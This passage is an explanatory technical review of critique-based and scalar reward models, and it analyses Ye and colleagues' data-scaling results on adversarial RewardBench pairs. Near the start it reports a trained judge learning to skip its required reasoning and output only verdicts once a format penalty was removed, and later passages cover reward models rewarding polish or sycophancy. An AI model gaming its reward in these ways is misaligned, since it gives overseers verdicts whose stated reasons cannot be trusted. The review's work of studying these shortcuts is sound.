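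This reward depends only on the verdict. A judgment that picks the chickpeas because "shorter answers are better" gets the same +1 as one that mentions the oven. The model may even stop writing assessments. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that works in two turns. It first chooses a few criteria and notes possible faults, then uses these to reread the responses and give a verdict. When they removed the penalty for breaking this format, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only the verdict.

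A format rule can make the model write a critique but can't make the critique sound. With only two possible verdicts, a judgment based on poor reasons will often be right by chance, and training will then reinforce the poor reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with an additional model that learns from human critiques. For each pair, it lists the points that a good critique should cover and checks the generated critique against them. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the quality of the critique is

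q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one has a quality, q, of 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a multiple of q, so good reasons now raise the reward only when the verdict is also right. Human critiques are expensive, and only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came with one. The additional model learned from those what a critique should cover, then helped train the reward model on the other 48,000, but it isn't used when the reward model scores responses.

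*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common way to turn a verdict of "A" into a score, which is to use the log-probability that the model assigns to "A" as its final answer. This score applies to a pair of responses, so it doesn't directly rank a larger set. Choosing the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, each with its own written judgment.

### A scalar head that reads the reasoning

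*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a scalar head. In its design, LatentRM, a critic reads the prompt and all the candidate responses together. It then writes a reasoning trace containing criteria, along with an evaluation and a score out of ten for each response. A separate scalar reward model, which starts as a copy of the critic, reads the prompt, the responses and the trace. It calculates its own score for each response from its internal state at the point just before the critic's written score.

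The scalar reward model learns from rankings of two or more responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry, gives the probability of a ranking from best to worst as

P(ranking) = ∏ᵢ e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sᵢ₊₁) + … + e^(sₖ)),

where sᵢ is the score of the response in place i and k is the number of responses. The formula repeatedly picks a winner from the responses that remain. With two responses, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

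The critic's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the scalar reward model gives to the correct ranking after reading the critic's trace. Suppose the critic writes two traces about the dinner pair. After a trace that mentions the oven, the scalar reward model gives the correct ranking a probability of 90%, so the reward is log 0.9, or −0.11. After a trace that discusses only the layout, the probability is 40% and the reward is −0.92. Training makes the first trace more likely because its reward is above the average of −0.51, and makes the second less likely because its reward is below it. (Lee and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt.) Both models update at every step, and the scalar reward model always trains on the critic's current traces. In Critic-RM, by contrast, the critiques in the training data stay fixed while the model's own writing changes.

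Unlike a simple right-or-wrong verdict, this reward measures how much a trace helps the scorer. It doesn't measure whether the trace is true. An accurate trace presumably predicts the labels most reliably across many kinds of prompt, but if annotators favoured formatting, a trace that praised formatting would help too.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version whose critic was rewarded for putting its own written scores in the right order. When the written scores were wrong, LatentRM's scalar head recovered the correct order much more often than the scalar head in that version. The critic seems to write more useful evidence when it isn't rewarded for getting its own scores right.

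### What the writing costs

| Design | Source of the critique | Responses at a time | Output | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside critic | A separate chat model, not trained for the task | One | Number | A paragraph from a model that may be larger than the reward model |
| CLoud | The reward model, after imitating a stronger one | One | Number | Several paragraphs, multiplied if scores are averaged |
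| Critic-RM | The reward model, after training on its own selected critiques | One | Number | One critique, multiplied if scores are averaged |
| RM-R1 | The reward model, after imitation and reinforcement learning | Two | Verdict in text | One long judgment per pair |
| LatentRM | A critic trained to help the scalar head | Two or more | Number for each response | One long trace per group, then a scoring pass |

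Writing a critique is slower than producing only a score. A scalar reward model processes the prompt and response in a single pass through the network, while a critic needs a further pass for every token it writes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which RM-R1 wrote about 900 tokens per judgment.

Jiao and colleagues timed several reward models on the same two processors. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds per item, and one with 70 billion took 0.25 seconds. The smallest RM-R1 model they timed, also with 7 billion parameters, took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as long as the smaller scalar model. Their own two-turn model with 8 billion parameters took 9.5 seconds. The survey also lists a gap of only about five to one for a different pair of models. The ratio depends heavily on how much text the model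 generates and how many items the hardware processes at once.

The difference in scoring time adds up when training a policy. Lee and colleagues ran a short experiment of 100 steps, each with 128 prompts and four responses per prompt, for a total of 51,200 responses. Scoring them one at a time would take 13 minutes at 0.015 seconds each and three days at 5.1 seconds each. Real systems score many responses in parallel, and Jiao and colleagues point out that the policy can keep training while it waits for scores. Both reduce the delay, but not the amount of computation.

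An outside critic can take more compute to run than the reward model. Ye and colleagues, in their experiment on training-set size, used Command R+ (103 billion parameters) to write critiques for a reward model with 35 billion. Preparing the training data also takes a lot of compute. Their largest training set needed 400,000 critiques. CLoud needs four critiques per pair, two from the large model and two of its own, and Critic-RM needs twenty before refinement.

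A judge that writes less is cheaper to run. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces most of the written reasoning with a shorter sequence of internal steps that aren't words. When this model and an ordinary judge that reasons in writing each had to take exactly 50 steps, their running times differed by less than 2%, so the savings come from taking fewer steps. But people can't read the internal steps directly, and interpreting them takes a separate procedure.

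The survey suggests another option, in which a low-compute scalar model ranks all the candidates and a generative model judges only the best or most doubtful ones. This works well if the scalar model's errors are random, but if it systematically favours polished responses, it may discard better, less polished ones before the generative model can evaluate them.

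## Does accuracy on adversarial pairs fall more slowly with critiques as training data grows?

Accuracy on adversarial pairs fell more slowly with critiques in the one published experiment on this question, by Ye and colleagues, but the evidence is thin. They published the result as a curve without numbers and reported no repeated runs. The reward models trained on the least data also did so badly on ordinary chat pairs that their good scores on Chat Hard may have little to do with good judgement.

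### The scaling experiment

Ye and colleagues trained two reward models, one with critiques and one without, on each of four datasets containing 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs. Command R+, a model from Cohere, which employed most of the team, generated all the critiques. All the reward models started from the same 35-billion-parameter base model, which Cohere had also used to make Command R, a chat model smaller than Command R+.

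They then measured pairwise accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431), which covers mathematics and code.

Ye and colleagues report in an appendix that accuracy on Chat Hard dropped less with critiques as the number of training examples grew. In the main text, they write only that critiques made the reward model more robust on Chat Hard and that the effect persisted across training set sizes. This means that accuracy was higher with critiques at each size, but not necessarily that it declined more slowly.

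Neither sentence includes a number. The 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 both show Chat Hard accuracy only as a curve, and their tables stop at 5,000 pairs. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100%, so a two-point gap is a fiftieth of the chart's height, and any values read from the curve would be guesses. We therefore don't know how far accuracy fell without critiques or how much of that fall the critiques prevented.

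The cause of the drop is also uncertain, because more data meant more training. At 5,000 pairs, each reward model went through the data once in batches of 32, which took 155 updates. Ye and colleagues stopped after one pass because longer training led to overfitting. With the same batch size, one pass through 200,000 pairs takes 6,250 updates. The extra updates shouldn't favour either side of the comparison, since both models would get the same number at each data size. But the drop could come from making 40 times as many updates as well as from the content of the extra pairs.

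Ye and colleagues explain how they collected 5,000 conversations and labels, but not where the larger sets came from. If the extra pairs included other kinds of conversation, the curve reflects a change in the type of data as well as the amount.

### The scores at 5,000 pairs

Only the smallest training set has exact scores. Ye and colleagues used it to test more combinations, with three starting models and six critics. The table shows the two strongest critics.

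| Starting model | Test | No critiques | Command R+ critiques | GPT-4 Turbo critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | Chat Hard | 64.3% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Command 35B, base | Chat Hard | 69.3% | 71.5% | 79.6% |
| Command R 35B | Chat Hard | 73.9% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | Chat | 20.1% | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Command 35B, base | Chat | 24.9% | 30.7% | 38.3% |
| Command R 35B | Chat | 38.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% |

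The scaling experiment started from the Command 35B base model, so its Chat Hard curves should begin at 69.3% (316 correct pairs) without critiques and 71.5% (326 correct pairs) with them.

The gain from Command R+ critiques is 2.2 points, or ten of the 456 test pairs, which could easily be chance. A reward model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 456), or about 2.1 points, so its score would typically differ from 70% by roughly that much depending on which pairs happened to be in the test.

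Because both models judged the same pairs, a more precise check would compare them only on the pairs where they disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 pairs, and the model with critiques was right on 15 of them, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 100 and split them 55 to 45, the lead would still be ten pairs, but a lead that large would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Ye and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements, but it was probably much higher than 20 because the models read such different inputs.

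The gain from GPT-4 Turbo critiques is much less likely to be due to chance. With them, the reward model got 363 pairs right, 47 more than without critiques. Given these scores, the two models can have differed on at most 233 pairs, and even then a lead of 47 would be about three standard errors. Command R+ critiques also raised Chat Hard accuracy for all three starting models, by 24, 10 and 14 pairs. These tests share the same pairs, so they aren't independent, but together they make a small real benefit at 5,000 training pairs more likely than the 35B result alone does.

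Showing that accuracy falls more slowly with critiques is harder than showing that it is higher with them, because it requires comparing four accuracies, with and without critiques at both a small and a large training set size. If their errors were independent, the difference between the two declines would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the declines would have to differ by more than eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold is probably lower, because all four models judged the same pairs and would share some of their errors, but calculating it requires each model's verdict on each pair.

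These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test pairs. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models. Ye and colleagues noticed that the LLaMA-2 reward models were sensitive to training settings when given critiques, and tuned the learning rate separately for each critic. They used a single learning rate for the 35B models and report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much a second run would have changed the curve.

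The scaling curve also uses critiques from only one model. Ye and colleagues never trained on more than 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques, which gave the clearest benefit, so we don't know whether the ten-point lead on Chat Hard would have grown or shrunk with more data.

### The overall score and the figure of 40

Unlike the Chat Hard score, the overall RewardBench score generally rose as the training set grew, both with and without critiques. Critiques helped the overall score most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and by about 200,000 pairs the scores with and without critiques were similar.

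This is compatible with a lasting advantage on Chat Hard, because Chat Hard has little influence on the overall score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes RewardBench's standard score as the mean of the four parts, which gives Chat Hard a weight of 25%. Ye and colleagues say that they followed RewardBench's weighting, but the 6.2-point gain they report for Command R+ critiques is closer to what their table gives if every pair counts equally (6.1 points) than if every part does (4.9). Counted by pair, Chat Hard has a weight of only 15%, and Reasoning has 48%. A five-point advantage on Chat Hard would then add less than one point to the overall score, too little to see on a curve. (Neither method reproduces the 14 points that they report for GPT-4 Turbo, so the exact formula remains uncertain.)

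Ye and colleagues describe the Reasoning results inconsistently. They write in one place that the two models converge "with 20k training examples", and in another that critiques consistently did better. The chart shows no training set of 20,000 examples, and the number may be a misprint for 200,000. Their account of Chat Hard is consistent, and they repeat in their discussion of limitations that critiques still helped when data were abundant.

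Their best-known estimate, that a high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs, also comes from the overall score. The reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques scored higher overall than the one trained on 40 times as many pairs (200,000) without critiques. With Command R+ critiques, 5,000 pairs did about as well as 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18.

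The ratio of 40 applies to a pair with both of its critiques, one per response, not to a single critique. Ye and colleagues state it this way in their conclusion. Forty is also a minimum in one respect, because they had no larger set of pairs without critiques to compare with.

More importantly, the ratio overstates how much the training data contributes, because some of the advantage over the plain model must come from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques of the test responses at scoring time. A developer who replaced 200,000 labels with 5,000 labels and 10,000 critiques based on this ratio would still need to run GPT-4 Turbo throughout policy training.

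The plain model's accuracy on Chat Hard started at 69.3% and fell as data were added, while 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques gave 79.6%. If adding plain pairs lowers accuracy, no number of them is equivalent to a critique, so the ratio between the two is undefined for adversarial pairs.

### Why the Chat scores matter

Trained on 5,000 pairs without critiques, the 35B reward model got 24.9% of the Chat pairs right, far below chance, so it systematically chose the worse response. Chat is supposed to be the easy part of RewardBench. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes its pairs as a good response against a bad one in general conversation. The same reward model got 36.8% right on PandaLM, a separate test with 762 prompts and human labels.

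The model trained on 5,000 pairs got three-quarters of the Chat pairs wrong, but its Chat Hard score was within about two points of that of a reward model Cohere had submitted to the RewardBench leaderboard in May 2024. The preprint lists the Cohere model's scores as 96.4% on Chat and 71.3% on Chat Hard.

Ye and colleagues report that Chat accuracy then rose from far below chance to 91% with 10,000 pairs, while Chat Hard accuracy fell as data were added. The 10,000-pair size appears on their charts but not in their list of training sets.

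A penalty on polished responses would explain both changes in score. The more polished response is usually the better one in ordinary pairs and the worse one in adversarial pairs. A reward model that penalized polish would therefore fail on Chat and succeed on Chat Hard, and one that came to reward polish would do the reverse. This is an untested inference from the scores, and Ye and colleagues don't propose it.

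A rough calculation shows that such a dislike could be enough. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and always picks the plainer response. Suppose also that the plainer response is better in 25% of Chat pairs, 80% of the 319 adversarial pairs in Chat Hard, and 40% of Chat Hard's other 137 pairs, which are invented but plausible numbers. The model would then score 25% on Chat and 68% on Chat Hard, close to the actual scores of 24.9% and 69.3%.

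Results from other models also suggest that a model can score well on Chat Hard for reasons other than good judgement. In tests by Lambert and colleagues in 2024, the chat model Qwen1.5-14B got 83.6% of the Neighbor pairs right, in which the wrong response answers a similar but different request. GPT-4 Turbo got 53.0%. On LLMBar's natural pairs, which weren't designed to make the worse response look attractive, Qwen got 71.0% and GPT-4 Turbo 97.0%. It's hard to believe that the weaker model was better at noticing off-topic answers. Even the smallest Qwen1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, got 75.4% of Neighbor pairs right but only 58.0% of natural ones. In contrast, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on preferences, got 32.8% of Neighbor pairs and 90.0% of natural ones right.

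The same breakdown would help show whether Ye and colleagues' plain model gave polished responses lower scores when trained on 5,000 pairs. If it did, it should have done well on Neighbor and GPTInst and poorly on the natural and MT-Bench pairs, but they published only the combined score.

The dislike probably came from the training data or procedure rather than an accident in one run. All three starting models scored below 40% on Chat without critiques, including Command R, which Cohere had already trained on a large amount of preference data. Across the 21 combinations of starting model and critic (counting no critic as one option), only a LLaMA-2 reward model with critiques from the weakest critic scored above 50% on Chat. It also had the lowest Chat Hard score, 49.3%. Compared with the same model without critiques, its accuracy was 37 points higher on Chat and 15 points lower on Chat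 Hard. Extra training data seems to have produced a similar trade-off.

Other researchers have seen milder versions of this trade-off. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes two alternatives to the usual training loss that slightly improved Chat Hard but lowered Chat. When Park and colleagues added their debiased pairs to a reward model's training, its Chat Hard score rose 15.6 points, while its Chat score fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. That reward model still did well on both, so a high Chat Hard score doesn't require a low Chat score.

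### What the drop would then mean

If the plain model initially favored less polished responses, its first Chat Hard score was inflated. The later fall is then partly the loss of a bias that happened to help, and it would be misleading to call it a loss of robustness. A model that picks the less polished response regardless of the request is as easy to exploit as one that picks the more polished response, and a policy trained against it would learn to write badly in a different way. Under this explanation, most of the fall should also come early, around the point where Chat accuracy jumps, and later data should reduce Chat Hard accuracy much less.

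Critiques could still slow such a fall by increasing the share of pairs that a reward model judges on substance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model always gets those pairs right and judges the rest by polish. It gets 60% of the rest right while it penalizes polish, but only 30% once it rewards polish. Without critiques, a model that judges 20% of pairs on substance would fall from 68% to 44% accuracy, a loss of 24 points. If critiques raise that share to 30%, accuracy would fall from 72% to 51%, a loss of 21 points.

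In this example, critiques lead the reward model to judge an extra tenth of the pairs on substance at both training set sizes. Accuracy falls more slowly because the model judges fewer pairs on polish. So a slower decline could come from a constant benefit, and doesn't have to mean that critiques counteract a growing harm from more data.

A less favourable reading is that the model with Command R+ critiques may have penalised polished responses a little less at the start, and so had less of an artificial advantage on Chat Hard to lose. At 5,000 pairs, it did slightly better on Chat than the plain model (30.7% against 24.9%). If so, its first Chat Hard score should have been lower than the plain model's, but it was higher, though by only ten pairs.

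The GPT-4 Turbo results are the best evidence that critiques help the reward model judge quality. With those critiques, the 35B model got 48 more Chat pairs and 47 more Chat Hard pairs right than the plain model. If the critiques had only changed how much it favoured polished responses, one score would have risen and the other fallen. Both rose substantially, so the critiques must have given the model some information about which responses were actually better. It still got most of the Chat pairs wrong, so the critiques had not eliminated whatever made the plain model prefer the worse response.

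### Is there a replication?

No later study appears to have repeated the original scaling experiment, varying the amount of training data with and without critiques, and reported accuracy on adversarial pairs separately. The Critic-RM paper comes closest. It compares Critic-RM, an ordinary reward model and its own version of Ye and colleagues' design, each trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the data. Critic-RM did best at every size, but the paper reports only overall RewardBench accuracy for this comparison, which could hide a fall on Chat Hard, as it could in the original experiment. More recent work tends to keep the data fixed and vary the method. For example, Li and colleagues trained on a single mixture of 60,000 pairs from six areas.

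A different team, led by another researcher named Ye, tested a closely related idea by varying how misleading the training data are while keeping the amount fixed. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a generative reward model called Con-J, which reads two responses, explains which is better and gives a verdict. Con-J writes several judgements of each pair, and training makes those with the right verdict more likely and those with the wrong verdict less likely.

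According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a Bradley–Terry reward model may learn to score math solutions by how detailed they are because it can't easily check whether the answers are correct.

Ye, Li and colleagues tested whether written explanations make a reward model less prone to such shortcuts. They took mathematics pairs with a correct, preferred answer and a wrong one, then planted a superficial feature. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in a more conversational format and the wrong ones in a more formal format. In the other, it lengthened the correct answers with a paraphrase that added nothing new. The researchers varied the share of training pairs with the planted feature from none to all. For the adversarial test, they reversed the feature, so that, for instance, the wrong answers had the padding.

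The experiment compared Con-J with a scalar reward model and a version of Con-J that gave only verdicts, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. When every training pair had the planted feature, all three models got over 99% of the training pairs right, so each had the chance to learn the shortcut.

Con-J was more robust than the scalar model to biased training data, partly because of its explanations. When more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the length bias, Con-J without explanations did significantly worse than the full version on the adversarial test, where the superficial feature was misleading. The two versions did about equally well on unmodified test pairs.

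The Con-J experiment is better controlled than the scaling experiment, because the researchers knew which feature was misleading and could increase it gradually. It supports the idea that writing reasons makes a reward model less dependent on a shortcut in its training data. But Con-J compares two responses and learns to write its own explanations, while Ye and colleagues' reward models take critiques from a fixed critic as input. Real preference data also contain many weak and overlapping biases, and their share doesn't necessarily rise as a dataset grows. If 200,000 pairs are no more biased than 5,000, the Con-J result can't be used to predict the effect of adding data.

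Ye, Li and colleagues varied the amount of training in a separate experiment, but without an adversarial test. They asked GPT-4o to rate explanations from versions of Con-J trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgements. With more training, the verdicts became more accurate and the explanations more correct, but the two became less consistent. In one example, soldiers have to build 2,000 metres of line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. One response subtracts wrongly and concludes that they need 700 metres a day for the last two days, while the other correctly gives 475. Con-J chose the correct response, but its explanation described the incorrect one as accurate and left out the subtraction mistake.

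The researchers suspect that this happens because the labels reward only the verdict, so the verdict improves faster than the reasons. Something similar could happen to a scalar reward model that reads critiques. The critique may be the most useful evidence available at 5,000 labels, but by 200,000 the model has had many more chances to learn cues from the responses themselves, including superficial ones, and may rely less on the critique. That would fit the narrowing gap in overall score, but Ye and colleagues didn't measure how much their reward models relied on the critiques at each training set size.

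## Does more preference data make ordinary reward models worse on adversarial pairs?

More preference data does not generally make ordinary reward models worse on adversarial pairs. In the largest experiment on this question, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models kept improving on adversarial pairs up to about 15 million training pairs. A decline like the one Ye and colleagues reported is still possible under some conditions, and a very simple model of a reward model shows which ones.

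### A reward model with two features

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a reward model detects only two properties of a response and adds them up:

score = a × quality + b × polish.

Training sets the weights a on quality and b on polish. If the right response in an adversarial pair leads by 1 in quality and trails by 2 in polish, its lead in score is a − 2b. With a = 1, it wins by 0.6 when b = 0.2 and loses by 0.6 when b = 0.8, with the order flipping at b = 0.5.

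In an ordinary pair, the better response might lead by 1 in both quality and polish. The same increase in b then widens its reward margin from 1.2 to 1.8, which lowers the training loss. Training will therefore raise b if annotators usually choose the more polished response.

More data can raise b only until it reaches the value that best fits the labels, which should happen quickly because polish is easy to detect. After that, more pairs of the same kind only make the estimate more precise. Quality is harder to detect, so a should grow more slowly. Accuracy on adversarial pairs might then fall at first, level off, and recover as a keeps growing. The fall would be larger if b started below zero, as the low Chat scores of Ye and colleagues' smallest reward models suggest it did.

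A critique could restore the right order by making quality easier to detect, so that training can put more weight on it. If b stays at 0.8, the right response wins once a exceeds 1.6, and at a = 2 it leads by 0.4.

Critiques might also lower b, because a reward model that can't read quality well will use polish as a substitute. Suppose annotators care only about quality, but quality and polish have a correlation of 0.5. Scale both to have variance 1, and let the reward model read quality with a random error of variance v. The best linear estimate of quality then has the weights

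a = 0.75 / (0.75 + v) and b = 0.5v / (0.75 + v).

If the error is large (v = 3), the weights are a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and the right response in the adversarial pair scores 0.6 lower than the wrong one on average. If a critique reduces the error to v = 0.25, a rises to 0.75, b falls to 0.125, and the right response scores 0.5 higher. More labels alone wouldn't change these weights, which are already the best possible for that level of error. More data helps only if it trains the reward model to judge quality more accurately.

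More data also can't remove a preference that annotators really have. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward that training would produce with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity. That reward can still be higher for responses that agree with the user if annotators systematically prefer them.

### Fifteen million forum pairs

Wang and colleagues took their pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as better. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

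Wang and colleagues then measured the loss on three adversarial test sets: LLMBar, OffsetBias, and the chat pairs from RM-Bench with an inserted factual error. For all three model sizes, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced it by about the same percentage. They suggest that the known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data.

The trend didn't hold on every test. On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests based on the opinions of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

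The order in which the models learned fits the two-feature illustration. Wang and colleagues split held-out forum pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% when the better answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly flat on the first group and kept rising on the second. With more data, the models' choices also tended to correlate less with length or formatting, though still more than the votes did.

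In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in much smaller reward models, with 435 million parameters. They compared a model trained on three datasets with a later version also trained on a fourth, HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each model, they fitted an equation like the one above, with 19 features instead of two. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 after the extra training, while the weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Because the added pairs were of a new kind, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more data. The later model was also still sensitive to tone, and often ranked pairs less accurately after the text was rewritten to sound more positive.

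### Why the two trends differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Chatbot conversations | Answers to forum questions |
| Labels | One annotator per pair | Net votes from forum users |
| Amount of data | 5,000 to 200,000 pairs | Up to about 15 million pairs |
| Reward model | 35 billion parameters | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
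| Measure | Accuracy on all of Chat Hard | Loss on LLMBar and two other sets |

The two studies' ranges of dataset size barely overlap. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each of roughly 1,500 updates. Ye and colleagues' largest dataset would have lasted for the first 20 of those updates, while the learning rate was still warming up. Accuracy could fall over the first few hundred thousand pairs and rise over the next several million, in which case both results would be right.

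But another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that an early fall in accuracy is less typical. They trained ordinary reward models on three chat datasets, without any forum data, and measured accuracy on Chat Hard. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% with about 7,000 pairs, 61.5% with 100,000 and 66.0% with 800,000. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, 75.7% and 74.1% on the same datasets. Both models scored higher with the largest dataset than with the smallest, but the datasets also differ in content, so the gains can't be attributed to size alone.

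All six of those reward models scored above 97% on the ordinary Chat pairs, including the two trained on only 7,000 examples. Ye and colleagues' plain model, trained on 5,000 examples, scored 24.9%, so their curve started with an unusual model. Its Chat score suggests that it penalised polished responses. If it did, the decline most likely occurred because further training removed that penalty.

The source of the pairs could also matter. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its average RewardBench accuracy was 69.0% with Quora, 77.0% with Reddit and 84.4% with StackExchange. When they dropped the pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, accuracy rose to 85.4% with Quora but barely changed with StackExchange. If the pairs that Ye and colleagues added after the first 5,000 had a stronger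 bias towards polish, they could have lowered accuracy on adversarial pairs.

Random labelling errors are a weaker explanation, because they shrink a and b together, which slows learning but doesn't favour polish. Close pairs are more of a concern, because polish can decide the label when two responses are about equally good. Ye and colleagues' annotators rated the preferred response only "slightly better" in most pairs. The forum data partly test this concern. Training on pairs separated by one or two votes gave 79.9% accuracy on RewardBench, against 84% to 86% for wider gaps. On RM-Bench, however, the closest pairs gave the best result, so a narrow gap in votes doesn't clearly make a pair worse for training.

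A reward model's loss can fall even as its accuracy falls. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 pairs right by 1 point each and the other 40 wrong by 3 points each. Its average loss is 1.41. A later version gets only 55 right by 1 point each, but it gets the other 45 wrong by only half a point each, so its average loss is 0.61. Some of the improvement on LLMBar could have come about this way. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because Wang and colleagues' models also reached around 90% accuracy on OffsetBias and on the factual-error pairs.

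### How strongly annotators favour superficial features

The illustration assumes that annotators tend to choose polished responses. Recent studies mostly find this tendency, but it is modest and varies between datasets.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether annotators prefer responses that agree with the user. A language model rated how far each response endorsed the user's claim in 41,783 examples from three datasets. The two responses in a pair were often equally agreeable. When they differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one somewhat more than half the time. The table shows these results on the same scale as Bharadwaj and colleagues' figures for structure and jargon.

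| Feature | Dataset | Choices favouring the response with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | Skywork | 65.5% |
| Agreement with the user | Chatbot Arena | 58.9% |
| Agreement with the user | HH-RLHF | 58.8% |
| Jargon | Skywork | 54.4% |
| Agreement with the user | Community Alignment | 52.5% |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since it was often strongest where the user was right, as with valid factual claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, and on those pairs the more agreeable response won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. A reward model could therefore learn opposite preferences from these two datasets. Bhattacharjee and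 colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing the data before training.

Chosen and rejected responses can differ very little in average length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' correlations showed that reward models often favour superficial features more than people do. Flattery was an exception, since reward models chose flattering versions about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. General-purpose chat models used as evaluators chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Critiques could share this bias, because an outside critic is usually a similar chat model.

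Wang and colleagues also estimated how much style affects accuracy on Chat Hard by combining the reward model's score difference with a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text. For their 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 chat pairs, the correction raised accuracy from 62.5% to 81.3%. This overstates what a developer could gain, because Wang and colleagues chose the size of the correction to fit the test labels. In a test where the wrong response is often the longer one, such a correction can simply reward brevity. Still, the gain of nearly 19 points suggests that the reward model had a lot of useful information about quality that its bias toward style was overriding.

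### Changing the training data instead

If reward models fail because they give too much weight to polish, developers can try to correct that weight directly, without critiques. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data.

The first kind changes the quality of a response. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. For the vegetarian dinner, it might change the chickpea recipe to require an oven. The original then counts as the better response, and since the rewrite should change little else, the reward model has to learn from that difference.

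The second kind puts two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the user had asked how to renew a passport, the chickpeas and the lasagne would be equally useless, however polished the lasagne recipe was. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on such a pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is smallest when Δ is zero. In the two-feature illustration, both responses have zero quality as answers to the new question, so Δ is b times the difference in polish, and training pushes b towards zero. Nobody has to specify in advance which superficial features to remove.

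Crome raised Chat Hard accuracy by 7 to 17 points over ordinary training, across three base models and two types of reward model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs with mismatched questions and responses. Crome beat it on Chat Hard in only three of the six comparisons, though Crome had the higher RewardBench average in all six. In one test on a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome scored 7 points below RRM on Chat Hard without the tied pairs and about the same as RRM with them.

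The paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues developed alongside reWordBench changes the loss as well as the data. Their reward model learns to predict a human rating s, and they penalise it for scoring a response y and its paraphrase y′ differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

With this penalty, altering the Chat Hard pairs lowered accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. The penalty barely reduced the accuracy lost when Chat Hard pairs were paraphrased, from 6.6 points to 6.4. It helped more with other alterations that the reward model had not seen in training.

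Developers can also create pairs in which the worse response has a known appealing feature, as in OffsetBias. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a superficial feature to rejected responses, then trained reward models on the resulting pairs. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 to 5 points for structure and flattery. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

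Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalizing length made a policy's responses shorter but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't show whether a bias was removed or replaced by another. The paper surveys 30 published attempts to reduce bias in preference learning and finds that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was removed.

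### Comparing the gains with those from critiques

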